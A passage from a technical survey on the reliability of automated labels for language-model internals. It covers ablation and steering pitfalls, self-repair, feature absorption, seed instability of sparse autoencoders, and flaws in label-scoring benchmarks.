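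The pattern did not hold in every model. In Llama 3.1 8B, labels for the most damaging features scored slightly higher than those for random features, and in the two Gemma 2 models they scored about the same or somewhat lower. When the researchers removed the dominant direction before training the SAEs, the scores for the most damaging features in the five affected models rose to between 0.70 and 0.76. This suggests that the low scores came mainly from how the SAEs had divided up that direction, not from poor explainers.

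The same correction gave better features for editing in three models. The researchers picked five of the top 50 features and copied their activations from a sentence with a different subject, to try to make the model switch between "is" and "are". An edit counted as a success only if the model did not also switch when another noun in the sentence had changed. With the original ranking, the success rate was zero in GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Leaving out features aligned with the dominant direction raised it to 9.0, 31.9 and 4.2 per cent respectively. In Gemma 2 2B, it was about 65 per cent with either ranking. Labels played no part in the selection, so the experiment didn't test whether choosing by output effect works better than choosing by label. It does show that "effect on the output" is too vague a criterion, because a feature can be very damaging to remove and still be useless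 for controlling one particular behaviour.

### Activations the model would never produce

Steering can push a component well beyond any value it takes on real text, so the output may be poor evidence of what the component normally does. Gur-Arieh and colleagues limited this problem by choosing steering strengths that changed the next-token probabilities by a fixed, moderate amount. When they doubled the upper limit, steering a feature labelled as concerning purchases made the model repeat "purchase" over and over. A judge would easily match that text to the label, but the model would be unlikely to write it without steering.

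Ablation has a similar weakness, because zero may be an unusual value for a component in a given context. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore also replaced each feature's activation with values drawn from its own normal range. In GPT-2, only 4 per cent of the top 50 features had a match in another SAE when the researchers replaced activations at every token, compared with 83 per cent when they did so only where the feature was already active. Which features look most important depends heavily on how the activations are replaced.

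Edits to SAE features can introduce another error. An SAE never rebuilds the activation vector h perfectly, so a researcher who replaces h with an edited reconstruction also removes everything the SAE failed to capture. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the missing part by changing only the edited coefficients:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here D holds the feature directions, z holds the original coefficients, and z′ holds the edited ones. The result can still lie outside the model's normal range.

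Even an interchange intervention, which uses a value the component actually took, can succeed by a route that the model never uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe such a case from work by Makelov and others. Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first is 1 for years after 2000 and −1 for earlier years, but no later part of the model uses it. The second is always 0, but later layers would change the answer if it rose. The value along the direction halfway between them, d = (1, 1)/√2, varies with the first coordinate, so the direction could accurately be labelled "years after 2000".

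The layer's vector is (−1, 0) for an early year and (1, 0) for a late one. Their values along d are −1/√2 and 1/√2. Replacing the early year's value with the late year's adds √2 × d, or (1, 1), to the early year's vector, which becomes (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, so the answer changes. The label describes what d encodes and the intervention worked, but the model does not normally use d to answer the question.

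A null result can also mislead. Another component may make up for the one the researcher removed, or the model may not need the component for the task the researcher picked. A neuron that helps the model compare two dates might not matter when the model names the next year. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* accepts that a label might still prove right on some untried task, but argues that each failed task should lower our confidence in the label. A failure should lower it more if the task could have shown an effect. The task in the GPT-2 XL experiment could have, because swapping the neurons chosen by correlation changed the answers to the same prompts.

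## How other components change what a labelled component does

An ablation that does change the output can also mislead. Jonas and Kording (2017) showed this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They took an old microprocessor that engineers already understood, simulated it running three video games, and removed one transistor at a time. Removing some transistors stopped one game but not the others, so a researcher with no other information might have labelled one of these "the Donkey Kong transistor". That label would correctly summarise the experiment but misdescribe the transistor's job, which is to carry out a small part of some general operation, such as adding two numbers.

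Other parts of a language model can hide a labelled component's effect, cancel it, determine when it matters or take over some of its work. Nobody has a circuit diagram of the model to check the label against.

### Compensation after an ablation

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", to measure the importance of each layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next token. Its total effect is the change in that score when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output from another prompt and let the later layers react. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though the researchers had expected it to be at least as large because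 later layers build on earlier ones.

Later layers compensated when an earlier layer was ablated. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Some later feed-forward layers that had been lowering the token's score also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer. They worked with ordinary training text, including a million tokens for the model Pythia 1B, and defined

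self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the correct next token has a score of 10, of which one head contributes 0.5. Ablating the head removes that contribution, but the score falls to 9.8 instead of 9.5. Self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means the rest of the model has made up 60 per cent of the head's contribution. A small ablation effect therefore doesn't refute a label. The head may promote names, for example, even if the model can produce names almost as well without it.

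Some of this repair happens without any other component responding. Before a model scores the next token, it divides the residual stream by S, a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains counts for more:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × old score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

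If S/S′ is 1.02, the score in the example changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The 2 per cent change in scale therefore offsets 0.19 of the head's direct effect of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. They suggest holding the scale fixed during an ablation, or at least not replacing outputs with zero, which changes the length most.

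Another part of the repair comes from components that were already counteracting the ablated one. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.3 even though no other component has taken over the head's job. In Pythia 160M, a few neurons often accounted for much of this effect on a given token, but they differed between prompts. No neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined. Such neurons are hard to label from text because, as McGrath and colleagues point out, they respond to the model's own computations and may have no clear meaning in terms of the input.

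Self-repair varied so much from token to token that Rushing and Nanda thought a single explanation unlikely. For some heads and tokens, the score even rose after the ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is one explanation after all. In their account, a later component's response is a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is the dose, or size, of the intervention and γ is a slope that is the same with and without an ablation. The neuron above fits this description if it always subtracts 0.7 of whatever the head adds. Of 81 downstream directions in four models, 68 followed the rule. All of them came from one kind of task, a verdict on facts, so it is too early to say that self-repair in general works this way.

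Rushing and Nanda note that self-repair is usually incomplete and that a few components matter far more than the rest. So even if self-repair makes an ablation experiment greatly underestimate a component's importance, an important component will seldom look unimportant. The exceptions are narrow tasks where the repair is nearly complete.

### Backups that look idle

In one such task, GPT-2 small has to continue "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Earlier research identified three "name-mover" heads that help the model write "Mary", and eight "backup name-movers". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that ablating the three main heads changes the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Ablating the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

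Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model. The two can have the same activations, and ablating either one alone has no effect. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once with the main heads in place and once without them, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. A head that shifts the output by 0.01 with the main heads in place and by 0.40 without them is probably a backup, while one that shifts it by 0.01 both times probably isn't.

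The method ranked a documented backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers removed other trios of heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 per cent, so the result depends on which heads are missing. Only 8 of the 141 candidates were documented backups, so even a good ranking puts some other heads near the top. The average precision, which would be 1 if all eight came first, was 0.56. A researcher also has to know which main components to remove before looking for their backups.

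Even the label "backup name-mover" depends on the task. Rushing and Nanda point out that these heads also move names on more general text without any ablation.

### Layers that undo each other's work

Layers also counteract each other in unaltered models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the two contributions tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Unrelated vectors with the same number of dimensions (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B) would rarely have a similarity more than a few hundredths from zero. Doubling one layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly, so the second layer was reacting to the first.

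If a layer adds a vector v and the next layer responds by adding λv, the sum is (1 + λ)v. In layers that showed this effect, λ clustered near −1 and near 0.5 for the strongest parts of the previous layer's contribution, so the next layer removed some of those parts almost completely and strengthened others by about half.

An accurate label could be misleading if a later layer removes what the feature represents. Patrawala and colleagues give the example of the token "202" at the end of "1,808,202". One layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million" as candidates, and the next might use the rest of the number to remove the wrong ones. An SAE trained on the first layer would have a "thousand" feature that is active here, even though the next layer is about to remove that candidate. Someone reading the passage would think the feature had misfired.

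The researchers call this account "propose-and-reject" and did not test it. They suggest it may help explain why SAE features often fire on text that fits their labels poorly, but superposition could have the same effect. It can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 lacks the correction between layers and labels for its neurons are still often too narrow or too broad.

### Directions that cancel

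Two directions within one layer can cancel in a similar way. The example of the direction d = (1, 1)/√2, which seemed to carry "years after 2000", uses an argument from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023). In that example, the layer's vector is (−1, 0) for an early year and (1, 0) for a late one, and later layers react only to the second coordinate.

The label doesn't account for the effect of a second direction, e = (1, −1)/√2. Going from an early year to a late one moves the vector by √2 along d and by √2 along e. The movement along d raises the second coordinate by 1 and the movement along e lowers it by 1, so the coordinate stays at 0 and the answer doesn't change. An interchange intervention on d alone leaves out the movement along e, which always accompanies movement along d in the model, so the answer changes.

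Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common in feed-forward sublayers. In GPT-2 small, each sublayer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions of neuron activity have no effect on its output. Some of these will happen to vary with the concept a researcher is studying. An automatic search for a direction that changes the model's answer can combine one of them with a direction that could affect the output but normally stays constant.

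Makelov and colleagues found an example of this in the Mary and John task. Interchange interventions on one direction in a feed-forward sublayer suggested that it carried the position of the names, although earlier work had found that the sublayer contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction that did carry this information and confirmed it with other experiments. They think interventions on the residual stream are less likely to mislead in this way. Their argument also applies to editing facts in a model, because editing a layer can change the model's answer even if that layer doesn't store the fact.

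In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues showed that some intuitive and desirable explanations would also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The reply is a good reason not to reject a direction merely because part of it has no effect on later layers, but a successful intervention is still not sufficient evidence for a label. In the two-coordinate example, a researcher could repeat the intervention using only the coordinate that affects later layers. That coordinate is 0 for every year, so the answer would stay the same and the apparent effect of d would disappear.

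### One neuron, several heads

A neuron can do the same thing every time it fires and still take part in several different computations. Neo and colleagues studied this in neurons that each promote one token. For each neuron, they took the 20 prompts that activated it most, each ending just before the token the neuron promotes. They estimated how much each attention head activated the neuron by multiplying the head's output by the neuron's input weights. They counted a head as active on a prompt if this value was more than two standard deviations above the average.

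Some heads activated a neuron only in certain contexts. One head activated the neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". The neuron for "number" received input from one head in phrases such as "peaked at number one" and from another in phrases such as "passport number". Editing one of these heads could therefore affect the prediction of "number" in phrases about chart positions but not in those about passports. The label "predicts 'number'" is true in both cases but omits this difference.

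Neo and colleagues tested whether the heads mattered by setting each head's output to zero. In all three GPT-2 models they tested, the probability of the neuron's token fell more on prompts where the head had been active than on the others. The difference was highly statistically significant, but the falls were small compared with the original probabilities. They suggest that similar heads may have been active on the same prompts, or that backup heads may have compensated. The experiment can't show how much of the fall came through the labelled neuron, because zeroing a head removes everything it sends to the rest of the model.

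GPT-4 wrote a description of when each head was active, and these descriptions predicted activity on new prompts only slightly better than guessing. In GPT-2 Large they scored 0.575 on average, where guessing would score about 0.5. Some descriptions failed because the heads were active when a phrase was about to repeat, but each prompt repeated a different phrase, so GPT-4 had no shared wording to find. For several of these heads, it sometimes wrote that the head responded to longer prompts. The active prompts were longer, but often because of how the researchers had shortened the texts, so this description reflected a dataset artifact.

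### Features with exceptions

Feature absorption can keep a "math" feature inactive when an "algebra" feature is active, and it also affects simpler concepts. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature for words that start with S that may stay inactive on "short" and "small" because features for those words activate instead. According to *C2R*, Chanin and others found absorption in hundreds of SAEs in 2024.

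A small calculation shows why training favours absorption. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and the rest of the meaning of "short" as two perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. An SAE could represent "short" with two features at strength 1. It could also learn a single "short" feature that points halfway between the two directions and use it at strength √2. Both options rebuild the activation perfectly, but the second uses one feature instead of two and has a lower total strength (about 1.41 instead of 2). Training therefore pushes the S feature towards "starts with S, except 'short'".

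The exception also matters for editing. If someone removed the S feature to stop the model from using first letters, the model would still have the first-letter information for "short", because the "short" feature's direction includes it.

Scoring features one at a time is unlikely to reveal this. A rare mistake on inactive text hardly lowers the S feature's score, as with the label "years 2000 and 2001". The "short" feature can score just as well with the label "the word 'short'". A researcher has to look at the two features together to see that one is inactive where the other is active.

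*DECODE* has researchers compare pairs of similar features, shown with the passages that activate them, and judge whether each pair divides a concept sensibly. Separate features for algebra and geometry would pass, although a reader might not find one for mathematics as a whole. Two features that each fire on an arbitrary selection of mathematical terms would not pass. A dictionary of 16,384 features, the size used in the paper's case study with three experts, has too many pairs for people to compare, so the system trains a classifier on the researchers' first judgements and uses it to label the rest.

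Choosing which pairs of features to compare by how similar their directions are could miss some cases of absorption. In the example, the cosine similarity between the S feature and the "short" feature is 0.71. If the rest of the meaning of "short" had strength 3 instead of 1, the similarity would be only 0.32, and the pair might not be compared.

Jin and colleagues try to prevent absorption during training. The usual penalty sums the coefficients for each token separately. Their method adds a penalty that, for each feature, is the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients over a batch of tokens. The table compares the two penalties for ten S-words. One is "short", and the other nine activate only the S feature, at strength 1.

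| | S feature on "short" | "short" feature on "short" | Usual penalty | Added penalty for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No absorption | 1 | 1 | 11.0 | √10 + 1 = 4.16 |
| Full absorption | 0 | 1.41 | 10.4 | √9 + √2 = 4.41 |

Absorption lowers the usual penalty but raises the added one. To avoid merging unrelated features, the method compares each feature only with the one closest to it in direction, and gives the added penalty less weight when the two are less similar. Jin and colleagues report that the method reduced absorption and splitting without making reconstruction worse. Their mathematical guarantee holds only if the strength of the general feature meets a certain condition, as it did in 88.1 per cent of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked.

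### A different seed, a different dictionary

The features in an SAE also depend on the random seed used to train it. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 with the same data and settings, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs, but most features reappeared in nearly all of them and a smaller group in almost none.

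The stable features, which reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the SAEs, had higher detection scores than the unstable ones, which reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of the labels for unstable features and 11.3 per cent of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1 and 32.0 per cent respectively. Given only the labels, GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88 per cent accuracy. A label about a fragment of a word is therefore some evidence that the feature may not reappear, at least in SAEs like these.

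Unstable features are not simply noise, because the directions of the unstable features in one SAE together covered much the same region of the activation space as those in another, even though few of the individual directions matched. Similarly, two people could describe every position on a flat map, one by distances north and east and the other by distances north-east and north-west, without having any axis in common. A label for an unstable feature may therefore accurately describe how one SAE divides up a region, even though another SAE trained on the same model has no feature that fits the label.

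Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features from the SAE's reconstruction did little harm. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features fire less often, but this still damaged the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones. This seems to conflict with *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, which found that almost all the features whose removal did the most damage in GPT-2 had no close match in a second SAE. But that study selected the 50 most damaging features, while Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples from each group. Removing a random sample could do little damage even if a few unstable features were very damaging to remove.

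Researchers can reduce the dependence on the seed by combining SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several training runs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. Other researchers who trained their own SAEs would be more likely to find its features again, but the labels could still be wrong.

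## Audits of the scores that labels receive

Researchers usually judge whether a label is right by its score, and since 2025 several studies have tested how reliable these scores are.

### Labels for untrained models

If a high score showed that a feature reflects something the model has learned, the features of an untrained model should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the ordinary models and on three types of untrained model. One type kept the weights from before training. The other two had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, either throughout the model or everywhere except in the vectors that represent the tokens. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote and tested labels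 for 100 features from each SAE.

The fuzzing scores for the trained and untrained versions overlapped in the largest model, but the untrained versions scored relatively low in the smallest. Within this family, the scores therefore distinguish trained from untrained versions less well as the models grow. The result for the smallest model is consistent with a 2023 finding by Bricken and colleagues that label scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

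Heap and colleagues also checked that their test could produce a low score. They gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, and the fuzzing scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that untrained models score so well because they use the same vector for a token every time it appears, even though that vector is meaningless. An SAE can devote a feature to the vector for "papers", for example, and that feature is easy to describe.

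Random layers needn't destroy this structure. Suppose each input vector is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where z lists how strongly each direction is present. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

Because z has not changed, an SAE may still find the same features, though their directions are different. In small experiments, random networks even seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues do not establish which of these effects matters more in transformers.

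They did find a difference that the scores had missed, by measuring how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The entropy H measures how widely a feature's activation is spread across different tokens, and p is the share of that activation, in the feature's top examples, that falls on a particular token. A feature that fires only on "papers" has an H of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an H of 3. In trained models, the average H rose in later layers. In untrained models, it was usually lower, and the features did not become more complex with depth. The trained models also had some features that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate labels.

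The high scores for untrained models may be accurate, since some features of the shuffled model that Bricken and colleagues tested also had sensible labels. But a high score alone doesn't show that the model has learned a concept. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models, but they recommend routinely comparing scores with those from a randomised model.

Some of the labels could easily mislead readers. In one randomised model, a feature's top examples contained "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and it fired on "Stark" in all of them. Its label begins "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". Someone who read only the label would think that an untrained network represents authority.

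### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on a layer of Gemma 2 2B. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, each direction could move, but its cosine similarity to its starting value had to stay at 0.8 or above. In a third, the encoder stayed random, apart from the thresholds at which features become active.

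GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 features from each SAE, then used each label to judge which of 100 passages activated the feature, as half of them did. The average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one whose directions had to stay near their starting values. With a random encoder, only about 30 per cent of the features scored above 0.7.

The 0.88 is less surprising than it looks, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves a direction a lot of room to learn. A direction r can become

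d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction perpendicular to r. The cosine similarity between d and u is 0.6, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has almost no chance of starting within 0.8 of any particular true direction. But this doesn't stop the restricted SAE from learning a partial match.

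The encoder in that version was also trainable. The labels describe when a feature fires, which the encoder determines, so restricting the decoder tests the labels only indirectly. The SAE with a random encoder is a better test, and its features were clearly harder to label.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports an audit of SAEBench that shuffled the decoder of a widely used SAE for Gemma 2 2B, so that each feature fired on the same text as before but had another feature's direction. The average label score stayed at 0.790, while the score on a test of editing facts fell from 0.697 to 0.290. An SAE with random weights, adjusted to have about as many active features per token, received a label score of 0.694. Label scores can therefore distinguish a trained dictionary from an entirely random one, but they can't detect that a feature has the wrong direction,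 even though steering depends on that direction.

Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar editing test, in which the SAE with restricted directions scored 0.73 and the fully trained one 0.72. When they repeated the training with three seeds, the trained SAE was significantly better in 20 of 30 editing comparisons and better in 21 of 30 comparisons that tested whether a single feature could identify a concept. Their claim that their random baselines match trained SAEs is therefore too strong as a general summary.

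One possible defence of SAEs is that they represent concepts with groups of features, so a single feature need not mean much. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers label and steer features one at a time. If only groups have meanings, labels for individual features are much less useful. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

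### Test items that give away the answer

The way a test is built might also help a scorer do well. Chen examined fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small. Each test normally had 20 active passages and 5 inactive ones. Neuronpedia had cut the active passages to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which fell on the ninth token in 91.3 per cent of them. Fuzzing marks the most active tokens, so the ninth almost always had a mark. Inactive passages have no active tokens, so the program marked random positions instead. It restarted its random-number generator from the same seed each time, and those positions almost never included the ninth token.

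A rule that outputs "fits" whenever the ninth token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 without using the label or the words of the passage. The language models that were given the labels reached 0.838.

Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the program's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. A different version might have marked other positions in the inactive passages. If the ninth token is marked in 96 per cent of active passages and in no inactive ones, the rule scores ½ × (0.96 + 1) = 0.98. Inactive passages had an average of 3.6 marks, so if the positions were random, the ninth token would be marked in about 21 per cent of them, and the rule would score about ½ × (0.96 + 0.79) = 0.88. Chen calculated 0.880 for random positions, and the rule's advantage over the language models was no longer statistically significant.

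A second clue, the number of marks in a passage, depends much less on the reconstruction. Active passages averaged 1.9 marks and inactive ones 3.6, and the stored activations determine both averages. A rule that only counted marks scored 0.969.

The current version of delphi has a similar fault. It always marks the same position in inactive passages but rarely marks that position in active ones, and a rule based on that position scored 0.978 on items built with delphi's code. Chen also found that 10 of the 50 test examples for each feature had already been shown to the explainer.

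Chen suggests removing the clues by copying the marks for each inactive passage from a randomly chosen active one. No rule that uses only the marks could then be expected to score above 0.5. Chen worked this out mathematically but did not build such a test.

This does not prove that the language models used the clues. Three of them judged the same 11 active passages that had no mark on the ninth token, and each accepted 9 or 10. They also rejected all 5 inactive passages that had a mark there. They seem to have relied on more than the ninth token, though 16 passages are too few to be sure. But their accuracy tended to be higher on features where the counting rule also did well, so they may have relied partly on the number of marks. Giving the models labels from other features would be a more direct test, because a scorer that relied only on the marks would do just as well with the wrong label.

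Chen made that comparison with simulation scores. The test covered 49 features and used 64-token passages of ordinary web text, with the strongest activation at a random position. The best scorer was Jev, a commercial product whose developer does not disclose its architecture or training data. Its average correlation was 0.331 when it used the real labels and 0.013 when the labels were shuffled among the features. Guessing the same position for every feature scored at most 0.015. An open model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. The labels therefore carry information about when these features fire, and the evidence doesn't depend only on a closed product.

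Jev's average on Neuronpedia's cropped passages was higher, at 0.478. Those passages were also shorter, and more of them were active, so the clue may explain only part of the difference. The order of the features changed less than the scores, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between Jev's scores on the two sets of passages. The correlation between its scores on the cropped passages and those of a rule that always predicts the middle token was 0.51. Chen had decided beforehand to conclude that the clue distorted the ranking only if the second correlation was clearly larger than the first. It was smaller, so the test did not show that features had been reordered. But in trials with invented scores, the test detected a distortion reliably only when at least 70 per cent of the weight came from the cropping, so it could have missed a moderate distortion.

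Simulation scores for OpenAI's neuron labels have a related weakness. Half of each neuron's test passages are top-activating examples, so a scorer can raise its score by recognising those passages without knowing which of their tokens activate the neuron. OpenAI's files list the five strongest passages first. Across 400 neurons, a rule that predicted activity on every token of those five passages had an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4. GPT-4 did not see the passages in this order, so it can't have used this rule. Chen recommends reporting every score next to the best score that a rule can get on the same items without the label.

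### Scoring the same feature again

Even a test without such clues is of little use if a feature gets a very different score each time. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured this for about 250 features in each of two models, Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B. The researchers changed one part of the procedure at a time: the text collection, the random draw of active passages, the model that wrote the label, or the label's wording. Gemini Flash was always the scorer. They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation,

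ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

Variance within features is how much one feature's score changes when the researchers alter the procedure. Suppose the features' typical scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. If changing the procedure moves each score by a standard deviation of 0.05, the ICC is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0025) = 0.8, but if the standard deviation of those changes is 0.2, the ICC is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2. The researchers treat an ICC of 0.75 or more as good and one below 0.5 as poor. The table gives the result for Pythia, then for Apertus.

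| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Model writing the label | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Rewording a label barely changes its simulation and detection scores. But simulation scores from two draws of passages from the same collection are almost unrelated. With 250 features, two random lists of ten would share 0.4 features on average. The ten features with the best simulation or detection scores in one draw shared about that many, or fewer, with the ten best in another. Picking the best-labelled features from a single draw therefore depends largely on luck.

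Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording changed, although Paulo and colleagues had found that it agreed best with human ratings. This may be partly because the ICC compares how much each feature's score moves with how much scores differ between features. If nearly all labels get similar fuzzing scores, small changes are enough to alter their ranking. A low ICC therefore shows that a scoring method can't rank these features reliably, but the individual scores may have moved only a little.

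The results for different text collections are harder to interpret. A feature specialised in code might score well on GitHub code and badly on Wikipedia, and both scores could be right. The researchers accept this, but point out that reliability was also poor between the Pile and C4, both of which they describe as general web text. The Pile also contains other kinds of text, which weakens this argument. The results for repeated draws are better evidence of noise, because the text collection stayed the same.

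The labels stayed similar in meaning throughout, so comparing their wording would not have revealed the problem. The random draw also affected the scores far more than the type of SAE did. In Pythia, the draw accounted for 59 per cent of the variance in simulation scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7 per cent. The researchers conclude that one collection and one draw are not enough to compare two types of SAE reliably.

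Chanin found much smaller variation, but in the average score for a whole SAE. Over five runs, each with 1,000 randomly chosen features, the average label score was 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. With the same 1,000 features in every run, the standard deviation was 0.002. If the errors are independent, individual scores could still vary by about 0.06 from run to run (0.002 × √1000). A stable average for an SAE therefore helps little in deciding whether to trust one label.

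Even average scores can be unreliable guides when the differences between them are small. Chanin estimates that the scores of two SAEs, each scored once, must differ by at least 0.016 for the gap to be reliable. For samples of 200 features, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.036, which is larger than the 0.02 gap between the trained and restricted SAEs in the study by Korznikov and colleagues. Their test used more passages per feature, which should make it less noisy, but they ran it only once. In another experiment, Chanin compared four variants of one type of SAE, each trained from three seeds. Seven of the 34 measures showed differences between the variants that could be distinguished from chance, and label scores were not among them.

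### Tests with a known answer

Repeating a test can show that it is consistent, but researchers need cases where they already know the answer to check that it measures the right thing. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activation vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained four types of SAE, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

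When all the directions were equally common, three of the four SAE types reproduced about 67 per cent of the variation in the vectors but recovered almost none of the directions. One recovered only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, which fixes the exact number of active features for each vector, recovered 99.9 per cent. When some directions were much more common than others, which seems more realistic, the fourth type recovered 43 per cent and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, mostly the most common directions. An SAE can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from features that don't match the ones that produced them.

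We can't tell from these numbers how badly real SAEs do. Chanin used a more elaborate artificial model, in which some features could be active only when a more general one was. The trained SAEs matched its directions much better, with average cosine similarities of 0.56 to 0.79 between matched pairs.

Artificial data can also expose a faulty measure. One SAEBench score adapts SHIFT, the method for removing unwanted features from a classifier. To compute it, researchers train a classifier that confuses two attributes, such as profession and gender, then ablate the features most associated with the unwanted attribute and measure how much of the bias disappears. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true directions in artificial data, and 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than this one. On some real SAEs, the score also got worse as training continued. Chanin recommends that researchers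 stop using the score.

Chanin could not test label scores in this way, because the artificial directions don't stand for anything that a language model could describe. Testing the scores requires functions with known descriptions. FIND, a benchmark from 2023, uses such functions to check explanations, and Chen also cites sanity checks that Oikarinen and others published in 2025. A good score should be higher for the correct description than for one that is nearly right. Fuzzing could not meet this standard for the invented weekday feature, because it gave an incomplete label a perfect score. A scoring method that works on these functions could still fail on a language model, because designers choose functions that have a description, while some of the model's features may have no short one.

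## Case study: labels for mixture-of-experts experts

Herbst and colleagues tested their labels for experts in several ways and published the failures along with the successes, so their project is a good one to follow from start to finish. A mixture-of-experts layer adds up its experts' outputs, each multiplied by the router's weight for that expert:

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x)

In OLMoE-1B-7B, the router picks 8 of the 64 experts in a layer for each token.

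Researchers disagree about how routers divide up text. According to Herbst, Wermter and Lee, some researchers, including the developers of OLMoE and DeepSeek's models, hold that experts specialise in broad topics such as biology or code, while others, including the developers of Mixtral, hold that routing depends mostly on the token itself and on syntax. Herbst, Wermter and Lee argue that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX.

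Experts may also divide inputs in ways that people wouldn't choose. Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025), in *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, trained a small network to redraw sketches from five categories. The network made smaller errors when it could send sketches to any of seven experts than when each category had its own expert.

### Neurons inside experts

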